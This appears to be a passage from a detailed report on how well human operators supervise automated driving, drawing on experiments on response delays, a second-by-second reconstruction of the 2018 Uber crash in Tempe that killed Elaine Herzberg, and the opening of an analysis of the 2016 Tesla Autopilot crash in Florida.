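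A display of detected objects has a weakness in the dark, because drivers can notice that a pedestrian's box is missing only if they have already seen the pedestrian. A Tesla FSD Beta user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described an object in the road that the car's screen didn't show and that the driver didn't see until a passenger pointed it out.

### Looking at the object and still hitting it

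The best evidence that seeing a hazard is not enough comes from three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track in Sweden, reported by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed video of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments.

The participants supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 43 mph. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation and drove without a fault. The participants then came over a crest and could see an object in their lane, about 11 seconds ahead. For some it was a garbage bag, and for others an inflatable replica of a stationary car. The car in front soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about three seconds from it. The Volvo neither braked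 nor gave a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. The object came fully into view only 2.5 seconds ahead, and a driver braking at 0.7 g from that speed has to start about 1.4 seconds before reaching it. That left about 1.1 seconds to respond, which is within the normal range of response times for an alert driver. The other 55 drivers avoided the object, many by steering.

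The researchers had told participants that the system had limits and that they might need to intervene, for instance when there was an object in the lane. During the drive they reminded participants who looked away too much, and these reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Some participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not change how soon they responded or how many crashed. A few drivers hit the object without ever touching the wheel.

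Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. This fits the explanation that misplaced trust caused the crashes, but 74% of the drivers who avoided the object had also expected the automation to act or had been unsure, so expectation alone doesn't separate the two groups well. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the object, but they gave these ratings after the collision, and some may have been trying to explain the crash to themselves.

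### The added step

To respond to a hazard, a supervisor has to do everything a manual driver does and also conclude that the automation will not deal with it. This extra step is difficult because, until braking would normally begin, a car that is about to brake behaves the same as one that has detected nothing.

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson, 2018) applies a theory from neuroscience to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and works to reduce the gap between prediction and reality. According to this theory, supervisors who trust the car predict that it will slow down. Nothing contradicts that prediction while the hazard is still far off, and a gap appears only when the car should have slowed and hasn't.

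The time this leaves the supervisor depends on how the car usually brakes. At 45 mph, a driver who needs 0.75 seconds to get a foot onto the brake and then brakes at 0.7 g must decide to brake at least 2.2 seconds before the hazard. A car that normally brakes gently, at 0.3 g, starts about 3.4 seconds before the hazard. If it doesn't start, the supervisor has about 1.2 seconds to notice and decide. A car that normally brakes at 0.5 g starts about two seconds before the hazard, so a supervisor who waits for it to brake can no longer stop in time. Smooth, early braking therefore makes a car easier to supervise, even if late braking is equally safe when the automation works.

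The extra step takes no time if the supervisor already expects the failure. Another FSD Beta user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* was waiting to turn right while a woman stood at the crosswalk. The driver predicted that the car would try to hit her, and when the light changed it turned towards her. The driver could catch this edge case easily because the pedestrian was in plain view and the driver knew how the car tended to behave.

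### The time that waiting uses up

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured the effect of the extra step by having the same people drive and supervise. In a simulated town at 30 mph, each of the 48 drivers made one daytime and one midnight trip driving by hand, and one of each supervising with their hands off the wheel. About once a minute they met a possible hazard. Half of these became real, for example when a pedestrian walked out of an alley and crossed the road. In the other half, the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the other car waited.

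The automation kept the car in its lane and held its speed, but it didn't respond to any hazard, and the drivers knew this. Eye tracking showed that they looked at most hazards equally early whether they were driving or supervising, but they responded later when supervising. The table shows the delay in their first braking or steering. The averages come from Lee and colleagues, and the day and night figures are calculated from their statistical model's coefficients.

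| Hazard | Average delay | By day | After dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 1.0 s | 0.8 s | 1.1 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the lane | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |

When the pedestrian came from the left, manual drivers typically acted about half a second before the pedestrian became a real threat, and supervisors about 0.4 seconds after. Lee and colleagues suggest that the supervisors may have expected the car to respond despite a warning that it couldn't. They may also have needed extra time to get their hands back on the wheel. The study can't separate these two explanations. A rule about holding the wheel made no difference in the Swedish experiments, but holding the wheel involves drivers less than the continuous steering that helped George and colleagues' drivers.

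Supervisors were also less likely to respond to pedestrians who ended up stopping at the kerb. Manual drivers often slow a little in case someone steps out. Only this early caution helps when a van hides a pedestrian, so if supervising makes people less cautious, it would impair their performance most in scenes with occlusion.

Even a constant delay does more harm in hard scenes, because they leave less time to spare. The next table combines the shortest and longest average delays with the recognition distances from the closed-road tests described earlier. The assumptions are a speed of 45 mph, 0.75 seconds to reach the brake, and braking at 0.7 g.

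| Pedestrian, and where the driver recognises them | No delay | 0.6 s delay | 1.0 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective vest, 432 ft | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Dark clothing on the right, 150 ft | Stops, just | Hits at 27 mph | Hits at 36 mph |
| Dark clothing on the left, 75 ft | Hits at 39 mph | Hits at 45 mph | Hits at 45 mph |

Waiting does no harm when the pedestrian wears a reflective vest, but it results in a serious collision rather than a near miss with the dark-clothed pedestrian on the right. The supervisor's miss rate can therefore rise steeply with difficulty even if the delay doesn't change.

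The calculation may overstate the loss, because part of the delay that Lee and colleagues measured came from supervisors watching a hazard develop before they acted. A supervisor who first notices a pedestrian already in the road 150 feet ahead has no developing hazard to watch, and might respond almost as fast as a manual driver. But the Swedish results suggest that some would still wait, since those drivers had an obstacle directly in their path and less than three seconds to act.

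### Whether the loss grows with difficulty

Two of these studies varied the lighting, and their results differ on how much it matters. In the simulator used by Lee and colleagues, drivers first looked at the pedestrian coming from the left about half a second later at night (2.30 seconds versus 1.85), but lighting didn't measurably change when they braked or steered. The extra delay from supervising was not consistently larger at night across the three hazards.

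This is weak evidence that darkness and supervision don't compound each other. For the pedestrian from the left, the model's uncertainty range runs from a delay about half a second shorter in the dark to one about a second longer. The night scenes also had streetlights, and at 30 mph drivers had time to make up for seeing the pedestrian a little late. An unlit road at 45 mph would be a much harder test.

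Wang and colleagues found that drivers at night took control 0.59 seconds later than drivers by day, and that their odds of taking control at all were about 15 times lower. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 40. The night and day groups were made up of different people, 24 in each, but the roads, traffic and timing were the same.

The same experiment also compared hazards in plain view with hazards that were hidden at first. Drivers took over 1.06 seconds earlier when they could see the hazard from the start, and their odds of taking over were about nine times higher. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since nobody can brake for a particular pedestrian before that person appears. But each hidden hazard came with a clue, such as a parked car or an advertising board, that was visible for at least eight seconds. Most drivers evidently didn't use the clue to take over early.

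Wang and colleagues did not test whether the combined effect of darkness and occlusion was worse than the sum of their separate effects. They also did not test manual drivers, so they found that supervisors do worse in hard scenes but can't tell how much of the decline comes from supervising.

The two objects in the Swedish experiments give a limited test of the effect of ambiguity. Drivers showed surprise earlier at the stationary car than at the garbage bag, probably because the car is larger. But they began steering at about the same time for both and crashed at similar rates. The drivers' expectations about the automation may have mattered more than how easily they could identify the object. With only 21 crashes, though, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference.

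### Where supervisors look

The gaze data offer little support for Templeton's suggestion that safety drivers may be more diligent in complex situations, though none of these studies compared busy roads with quiet ones.

Drivers in the study by Lee and colleagues didn't compensate for the poorer view at night by looking at hazards earlier. They generally didn't look earlier when supervising either, although the automation had freed them from steering. The one exception was a pedestrian from the left who stopped at the kerb, and Lee and colleagues think this result may be a false positive. They also cite a review of on-road studies, which found that drivers scan less widely at night. A supervisor who does so is more likely to miss someone walking in from the side.

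*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people look further up the road when the car steers itself, and follow each point on their path for a shorter time. One explanation is that they are less sure where the car is going, so they sample the road more often. Looking further ahead could help supervisors spot a hazard early, but on a dark road they can see little beyond the headlights.

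Wang and colleagues found some evidence of extra vigilance at night. Sensors on the forearm and calf detected muscle activity more often at night than by day, and the researchers took this activity as a sign of readiness to steer or brake. Drivers also trusted the automation less in the dark. But they rated their awareness lower and took over later and less often. If they were trying harder, the effort did not make up for what they couldn't see. The paper's discussion describes awareness as higher at night, but its statistical results show the reverse.

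Comments from drivers in the motorcycle study support Templeton a little more directly. One participant felt more responsible during safety-critical moments such as overtaking, while others felt less responsible on a monotonous straight road or in light traffic. These comments describe how a few people felt and don't measure attention. Taken at face value, they would also make a dark, empty road the worst place for a supervisor, because people feel least responsible there and pedestrians are hardest to see.

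Gaze direction is an incomplete measure of attention. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of gaze during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Drivers who spent little time looking at the road ahead were more likely to crash, and they made up 70% of those who crashed. Drivers who stared fixedly at the centre of the road were also at greater risk, but a camera that checks only whether drivers' eyes point forward would classify them as attentive.

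Fatigue could make supervisors worse at the hours when scenes are darkest. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people tested after their usual sleep felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention when supervising than when driving. Lee and colleagues tested everyone between 9am and 5pm so that sleepiness wouldn't distort their comparison of light and dark. A test operator on a night shift faces darkness and sleepiness together, so the daytime results probably understate the risk.

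### A test that makes the same hazard hard for both

In all of these experiments the researchers scripted the failure, so the automation failed regardless of how hard the scene was for software. In the earlier notation, they measured parts of h(x), the supervisor's difficulty function, while holding a(x) fixed. Their results can show that supervisors miss more failures in the dark, but not that they miss more in the scenes where real software fails.

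A better experiment would first run real driving software through a large set of scenes and record where it fails. Supervisors would then ride through a selection of those scenes in a car that behaved as the software had, handling most scenes well so that people formed realistic expectations. The researchers would also plant failures in comparable scenes that the software had handled correctly. If supervisors missed more of the software's own failures than the planted ones, with the same time to respond to each, that would be direct evidence that the same scenes are hard for both software and supervisors. A separate group would drive the same scenes by hand, to show how much of the supervisors' poorer performance came from the scene and how much from supervising.

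Such an experiment would need many more drivers than these studies had. Suppose that supervisors miss 10% of easy hazards and 40% of hard ones, while manual drivers miss 5% and 15%. Supervising then raises the miss rate by 5 percentage points in easy scenes and 25 in hard ones. Researchers would need about 100 drivers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two increases, if each driver met only one surprise. Giving each driver several surprises would reduce the number needed, but after the first one a driver is no longer a typical supervisor.

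Experiments on the hardest scenes would also need a real unlit road rather than a simulator. The Swedish method could be run at night with a crossing dummy, dressed in dark clothes for some drivers and pale clothes for others. Track tests of the same car's emergency braking, with the same dummy and clothes, would then show whether the pedestrians the software failed to detect were also the ones drivers saw too late.

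## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's test software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and neither it nor the operator braked before impact. The car recorded what the software detected and where the operator was looking, so the two failures can go on one timeline.

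Herzberg stepped off a wide landscaped median on the driver's left. She crossed two turning lanes that were just opening up, then a through lane, and walked into the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling at about 45 mph. She wore a dark coat, jeans and white shoes. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet farther along the road. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to it, but a brick pattern there looked like a path to the road.

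### The last six seconds

NTSB investigators obtained the software's records from Uber and analysed video of the operator's eyes. The distances of 350 and 243 feet in the table come from the investigators, and the others are calculated from the car's recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 375 ft | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
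| 5.6 | 350 ft | Radar detects her and labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 325 ft | Lidar detects her as a new object, labelled "other" and assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 265 ft | Relabels her a vehicle, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 243 ft | Keeps the label and predicts that the vehicle will drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 235 to 165 ft | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
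| 2.6 | 160 ft | Relabels her a bicycle, first assumed stationary, then expected to ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 90 ft | Relabels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 75 ft | Relabels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | 60 ft | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
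| 0.2 | 10 ft | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 1 ft | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed from 45 mph only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Tempe police put the operator's upward glance at half a second before impact, slightly later than the NTSB did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

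### What defeated the software

Despite the darkness, the radar and lidar kept detecting Herzberg from first detection to impact, as she walked about 31 feet at a brisk pace. The software failed to work out her path from those detections because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It therefore treated her as a stationary object, or as traffic that would stay in its own lane.

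Where she crossed made this worse, since the software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet the fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Herzberg was an edge case mainly because Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing mid-block.

Darkness may still have contributed by limiting the camera data. On the recording from the software's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The software combined camera, radar and lidar data to label objects, and for the first three and a half seconds the camera may have added little. With a clear daytime picture, the software might have settled on a label sooner.

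Some evidence suggests that the sensors collected enough information to identify Herzberg despite the dark. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and accounted for the possibility of jaywalking. This newer version identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, at about 290 feet, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. However, this was Uber's own simulation, and its engineers could have tuned the software to prevent this particular crash.

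Uber's limits on braking probably mattered more than the much-discussed one-second delay before braking. The car was about 75 feet from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that surface, so immediate full braking from 43 mph would have stopped it in about 68 feet, just short of her. But Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g and limited how quickly it could build up, so reaching the cap would have taken 1.4 seconds. Under those limits, braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit fourfold.

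### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone streamed a television talent show throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

She told the NTSB instead that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's records show no interaction near the time of the crash. Green's *Death By Uber 1* reports that she later said she had only been listening to the show and was watching a work messaging app on another phone. In either account, she was looking at a screen instead of the road. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

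If the operator's glances away had come at random moments, her catch rate would have been about 66%, like that of the hypothetical inattentive supervisor described earlier. But they may not have been random, since her longest, at 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. A wide, quiet, familiar road gives an operator little reason to watch it, so the easy-looking scene may have contributed to her distraction, though two glances on one stretch of road are weak evidence for this.

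The operator had made this loop 73 times with the software driving, which fits the NTSB's explanation that she had grown complacent. Green's *Death By Uber 3* describes a simulator experiment by Fu and colleagues that supports this. When the software missed some crossing pedestrians, participants supervising it stayed alert and avoided them. When it detected every pedestrian for a while and then missed one without warning, most participants' cars hit that pedestrian.

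The operator also had some reason to wait for an alert. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car had sounded one because it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later and logged the event. But when the software began to suppress braking for Herzberg, it gave no alert until the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

### How visible Herzberg was

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult for either a computer or a person to avoid because of how Herzberg came out of the shadows into the road. Moir had seen the video from the car, which police then posted on Twitter, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The video seemed to support her account. In it, the road ahead is almost black, and Herzberg appears about two seconds before impact, her white shoes first and then the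 rims of the bicycle's wheels.

The video made the road look darker than it was. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour in the days after the crash and found visibility "considerably greater" than in the recording. They attributed the difference to the night-time conditions, the camera's resolution and the quality of its lens. A small camera exposes the whole picture at one setting, so a few bright lamps can leave everything else black, while a person can see across a wider range of brightness.

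The street had six lamps within about 600 feet of the crash site, and police found five of them working. The nearest lamp on the right stood 47 feet before the point of impact, so it lit the side of Herzberg that faced the approaching car. The NTSB calculated that the operator would have had a clear line of sight to her from the first radar detection until the impact.

Other factors made Herzberg harder to see. The reflectors on her bicycle's stem and pedals faced forwards and backwards, not towards the car. It had no spoke reflectors, which would have shown a driver that a bicycle was crossing. Its small headlamp was on but pointed across the road. The frame was red, which Green notes is hard to see in dim light. Low beams aim to the right, and she came from the left.

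The lighting was also weak. Green's *Death By Uber Part 2* reports that police measured 7 to 10 lux over most of the road, at most half of the 20 lux that the federal government recommends for crosswalks. They took these readings near the road surface, where headlights add the most light, so the level at Herzberg's chest and face was probably lower.

It is also debatable whether a driver would have expected her. Green calls it very unlikely that a pedestrian would appear there, and the road had no record of pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. In a one-day count that June, however, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a 500-foot stretch that included the crash site, although a nearby concert may have raised the numbers. An ordinary driver might reasonably have been surprised by someone there, but Uber had trained its operators for this hazard on a closed course, using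 motorised dummies that crossed away from crosswalks.

### How long an attentive driver had

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was near the end of a gentle left-hand curve and had not yet come out from under an overpass. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her then, because drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, as Herzberg stepped into the lane next to the car's. The NTSB reasoned that from then on she was within the area a driver normally scans.

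Investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. They therefore concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react.

That estimate looks cautious. The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact at full speed. But a car braking to a stop covers only half as much road in that time as one that keeps its speed. This car needs about 70 feet to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. By that calculation, the driver had about 2.7 seconds after the start of the straight to begin braking, or 4.4 seconds after the first detection.

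These times show how late a driver could start braking, but not when a driver would have recognised Herzberg, which the police tried to estimate.

### The police estimate

Four nights after the crash, Tempe police put an officer in dark clothes on the road with a bicycle and had another officer drive the Volvo towards the site at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the pedestrian from about 815 feet when she was at the edge of the car's lane, and from 637 feet when she was further to the left.

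The police used the shorter distance and reduced it in three steps, following a method from a handbook on driver perception:

- They multiplied by 0.67 to estimate what an average driver would see in a larger test, which gave 427 feet.
- They multiplied by 0.5 because a real driver would not be expecting a pedestrian, which gave 213 feet.
- They multiplied by 0.67 again to find a distance at which 85% of drivers would recognise her, which gave 143 feet, or 2.2 seconds at 44 mph.

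Police concluded that the crash was avoidable. According to the Los Angeles Times, officers calculated that an attentive operator who reacted at 143 feet would have stopped 42.6 feet short of Herzberg. To do that, the operator would have had to begin braking within about half a second, which is very fast for a surprised driver. With a response time of 1.25 seconds, the slow end of the range the police considered, the car would still have been going about 15 mph when it reached Herzberg.

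The police also argued that a driver who braked too late to stop might still have missed Herzberg. Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* reports their calculation that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds to walk. She would have gone 2.64 feet in that time, and she needed only 2.1 feet to clear the car. That margin of about six inches depends heavily on her keeping the same pace.

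### Green's objections

Green, who often appears as an expert witness, argues that the police test was unrealistic and that the police corrected its results with a "cookbook" procedure whose basis they didn't understand. Several of his points are sound. The test driver knew where a pedestrian would be. The halving rule, which Muttart and colleagues also reject, comes from a 1938 experiment with a dummy standing in the driver's lane, whereas Herzberg approached from the side. The officer also had far more time to look, because at 5 mph the car took almost 14 seconds to cover 100 feet instead of 1.6.

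Green also objects that the police measured response times badly. They timed the operator's response as 0.5 seconds, from the first video frame with her eyes above the dashboard to the moment of impact, although she had not begun to brake by then. He adds that the handbook's range of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds starts only once the driver has detected the pedestrian, and that nobody knows how long detection takes. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the car would have stopped 42.6 feet short.

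His alternative estimate is weaker. He says the NTSB found a sight distance of 350 feet, about half the police figure, and applies the police corrections to get 79 feet, or 63 feet with a stricter allowance for surprise. But 350 feet was the car's distance from Herzberg when its radar first detected her, not the limit of how far anyone could see. The line of sight was already clear, and nothing in the NTSB's analysis suggests that a person would have been invisible from slightly further back.

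A correction for surprise should start from the distance at which someone looking for her could see her, which was at least 637 feet in the police test. Applying it to 350 feet reduces the distance twice, once for the car's position and once for the driver's surprise. The stricter allowance also seems to count slow drivers twice, because it uses the ratio for the slower drivers in the 1938 test and keeps the police reduction meant to cover 85% of drivers.

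Green is right that Herzberg could not have been seen from 637 feet on the night of the crash, because the car was ten seconds away at that distance and she was probably still on the median. He also says that the police put their test pedestrian too close to the car's lane, 21.8 feet from the point of impact, at the near edge of the turning lanes. The NTSB instead places the test pedestrian just off the median kerb, further left than Herzberg was when the radar first detected her. Even if Green is right about the position, Herzberg passed that spot when the car was less than 250 feet away, and a warned observer could see a person there from more than twice that distance. (Green gives the car's distance as 322 feet, but the speed and time he multiplies come to 222.)

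The table shows what each estimate would mean for a driver. It assumes a speed of 44 mph, braking at 0.92 g, and a delay that starts when the driver recognises Herzberg, and it does not account for the chance that she would have walked clear. The 2.4-second column uses a simulator result from Merat and Jamson, cited by Green. People supervising a highly automated car took that long to respond to a vehicle entering from the left, compared with 0.9 seconds for people driving by hand.

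| Where the driver recognises her | Distance | Brakes after 0.75 s | Brakes after 1.25 s | Brakes after 2.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the car reaches the straight | 243 ft | Stops | Stops | Stops, just |
| Police method, average driver | 213 ft | Stops | Stops | Hits at 18 mph |
| Police method, 85% of drivers | 143 ft | Stops | Hits at 15 mph | Hits at 44 mph |
| Green, from 350 ft | 79 ft | Hits at 33 mph | Hits at 44 mph | Hits at 44 mph |
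| Green, with the stricter allowance | 63 ft | Hits at 39 mph | Hits at 44 mph | Hits at 44 mph |

The disagreement is almost entirely about recognition distance, which nobody measured for an unwarned driver on Mill Avenue. The test cited earlier gave about 75 feet for a dark-clothed pedestrian on the driver's left, close to Green's figures, but the streetlights and Herzberg's white shoes should have made her recognisable from farther away. If a typical driver would have recognised her at 150 feet or more, most alert drivers would have stopped or nearly stopped. Green's conclusion that "many or most" normal drivers would have hit her depends on a much shorter distance than the evidence supports, but some quite plausibly would have.

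Green's argument about geometry deserves more weight. Two objects on a collision course at steady speeds stay at the same angle to each other, so the driver would hardly have seen Herzberg move, and movement is what drivers notice. She would also have looked small until the last moment, then grown very quickly. But she was only about five degrees to the left of straight ahead, roughly the width of three fingers at arm's length, so a driver watching the road would not have had to look far to the side to find her.

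### Whether looking up would have helped

Green's *Death By Uber 4* goes further and argues that supervising automation impairs people so much that the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". The previous part of the series said that her odds of avoiding the crash, though very low, would "doubtless have been higher" if she had been watching. The two statements can't both be right, and the earlier one is easier to defend.

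The table supports a more moderate version of his argument. A supervisor who takes 2.4 seconds to respond stops in time only if she recognises Herzberg almost as soon as the car reaches the straight. If she recognises her at 143 feet, the distance the police used, the car hits Herzberg at full speed. So an operator who was watching the road but trusting the car could plausibly have failed too. The police never considered this because they used data only from people driving ordinary cars.

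The car's behaviour could also have misled the operator. In the last few seconds it began to slow for its right turn, gently at first and then by nearly 3 mph in one second. If she had noticed Herzberg, she might have assumed the software had detected Herzberg too. Uber's instruction to intervene only when a collision was imminent also encouraged her to wait.

Part of Green's criticism of the NTSB is that it contradicted itself by explaining that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation and then naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible, since the first explains why she was not watching, and the crash probably would not have happened if she had been. His broader point, that Uber had more time and information than she did to prevent the crash, is fair. Uber's cameras could have caught her habit of looking away from the road, but managers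 rarely reviewed the footage.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own warning and emergency braking system, City Safety, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists but shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems could not run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash and left City Safety on when testing resumed.

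Volvo simulated what the system would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction based on the video. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

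The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is its most doubtful assumption at night. The system needed its camera as well as its radar, and many emergency braking systems of that period performed badly in the dark, as earlier sections described. The simulated results are also better than the system's rated performance. It was rated for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly less than the car's speed when braking would have begun, and for a speed reduction of at most 28 mph for a pedestrian.

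Track tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before reaching it. The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP found that a Volvo with the same generation of equipment, travelling at up to 37 mph, could avoid an adult crossing in front of it.

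These results make it likely that City Safety would have prevented Herzberg's death or made the collision much less severe. It would have faced much the same scene as Uber's software, with fewer sensors, but it could have braked without first working out whether she was a vehicle or a bicycle travelling along the road. Much of the difficulty for Uber's software therefore came from its own design. A system with a different design could have been a better backup than the operator, especially one who was not looking at the road.

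A warning might have helped less, because an operator who looked up at the 2.5-second warning would have had about 1.3 seconds to find Herzberg and start braking. This operator had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier alert, though that alert was not urgent.

### Testing by night

Uber allowed its Tempe tests to run at night, and the NTSB's automation report lists "all lighting conditions" as permitted. This was reasonable for the software, since radar and lidar work in the dark, but the operator had only her eyes and the headlights. Uber's restrictions did not account for the possibility that the operator would be a weaker backup at night while the software performed the same.

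The operator routinely worked night shifts. She had started at 7:30 that evening, and her previous shift had lasted until about 3 a.m. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired, so fatigue doesn't explain this crash.

Instead of testing only in daylight, Uber could have lowered the cars' speed. When it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it limited them to 25 mph. At that speed, a driver who recognised Herzberg at Green's estimated distance of 79 feet and took 1.25 seconds to brake would have stopped with about ten feet to spare. The argument about sight distance matters much less at lower speeds.

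Uber also put a second person back in the car, a role it had cut in autumn 2017 after a tablet made logging events easier. Green says that person had used a laptop to confirm what the software detected. Darkness doesn't affect a laptop screen, so a passenger watching it might have seen the label on an object ahead switch back and forth seconds before either person in the car could make out a pedestrian. The screen would have had to show the labels clearly, and the passenger would have had to know what the switching meant.

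### Distraction or shared difficulty

The features of the scene affected the software and a person watching the road in different ways.

| Feature | Effect on the software | Effect on a person watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and dark clothes | Radar and lidar detected her anyway, but the camera may have helped less with labelling | Shortened the recognition distance, by an amount in dispute |
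| No reflectors on the spokes | No known effect | Removed the clearest sign of a bicycle crossing |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Left it with no expectation that she would cross | Made her less expected, though operators had trained for it |
| Pushing a bicycle | Probably contributed to the switching labels | Little, once seen |
| Curve and overpass | Little, since radar detected her before the straight | May have delayed recognition by up to 1.7 seconds |
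| Quiet, familiar road | None | Encouraged the operator to look away |

Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk was the only factor that clearly made the scene harder for both the software and the operator, though for different reasons. The software had no way to represent a pedestrian crossing there, whereas an operator had seen people do it but thought it unlikely. Darkness probably affected the operator more than the software. The two shared some difficulty, but much less than if both had failed because they couldn't see Herzberg.

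The operator's distraction is enough to explain her failure. If the crash had happened at noon, she would still have been looking at the console until a second before impact, when the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg. Daylight would have saved Herzberg only if it had helped the software. If the operator had been watching the road that night, she would probably have stopped in time or hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. Tempe is therefore mainly a case of distraction, not one in which an attentive supervisor missed what the software missed.

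The police reduced their estimate to 143 feet, a distance from which 85% of drivers would have recognised Herzberg. By their method, about one alert driver in seven would have recognised her only when closer than that, and some of those drivers would have hit her. If that share is roughly right, the crossing was hard for people as well as for Uber's software. An attentive operator would have been a much better backup than a distracted one, but perhaps not nearly as good as her record in ordinary traffic would suggest.

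## Other investigated crashes in which both missed the hazard

Few crashes leave as complete a record as the one in Tempe, where one camera filmed the road and another filmed the operator's eyes. In most other cases, investigators have to reconstruct why the automation missed the hazard, how long an attentive driver could have seen it, and where the driver was looking. The first person to call the scene hard may have done so before anyone took measurements, and may have had an interest in others believing it, so it matters who that person was.

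### A white trailer in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. The car passed under the trailer at 74 mph, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither he nor the car had braked.

Tesla was the first to call the scene hard. Its June statement, reprinted by WRAL TechWire, said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". The Loop quoted that sentence the same day in *Tesla being investigated after fatal crash linked to Autopilot* (2016) and wondered whether the crash had happened too quickly for the driver to avoid it.

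According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the road was straight and the Tesla came over a crest 1,132 feet before the point of impact, which gave the driver up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck. The truck had not yet begun its turn at that point, so the danger developed somewhat later. *ODI Resume* (2017), which summarises a separate NHTSA investigation, estimates that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to reach the brake and then brakes at 0.7 g must start moving to the brake 3.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. That left nearly four seconds to recognise the truck and decide to brake.

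The light was also better than Tesla implied. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness driving the other way, towards the sun, told investigators that glare was not a problem. A sunlit white trailer can blend into a pale sky, but a rough calculation suggests that the sky was not behind this one for much of the time when the driver could have acted. The road sloped down to the intersection at about 2%, so the driver approached the truck from above. If the slope was even and the trailer was 13.5 feet tall, the whole trailer was below the horizon, against road and land, until about four seconds before impact.

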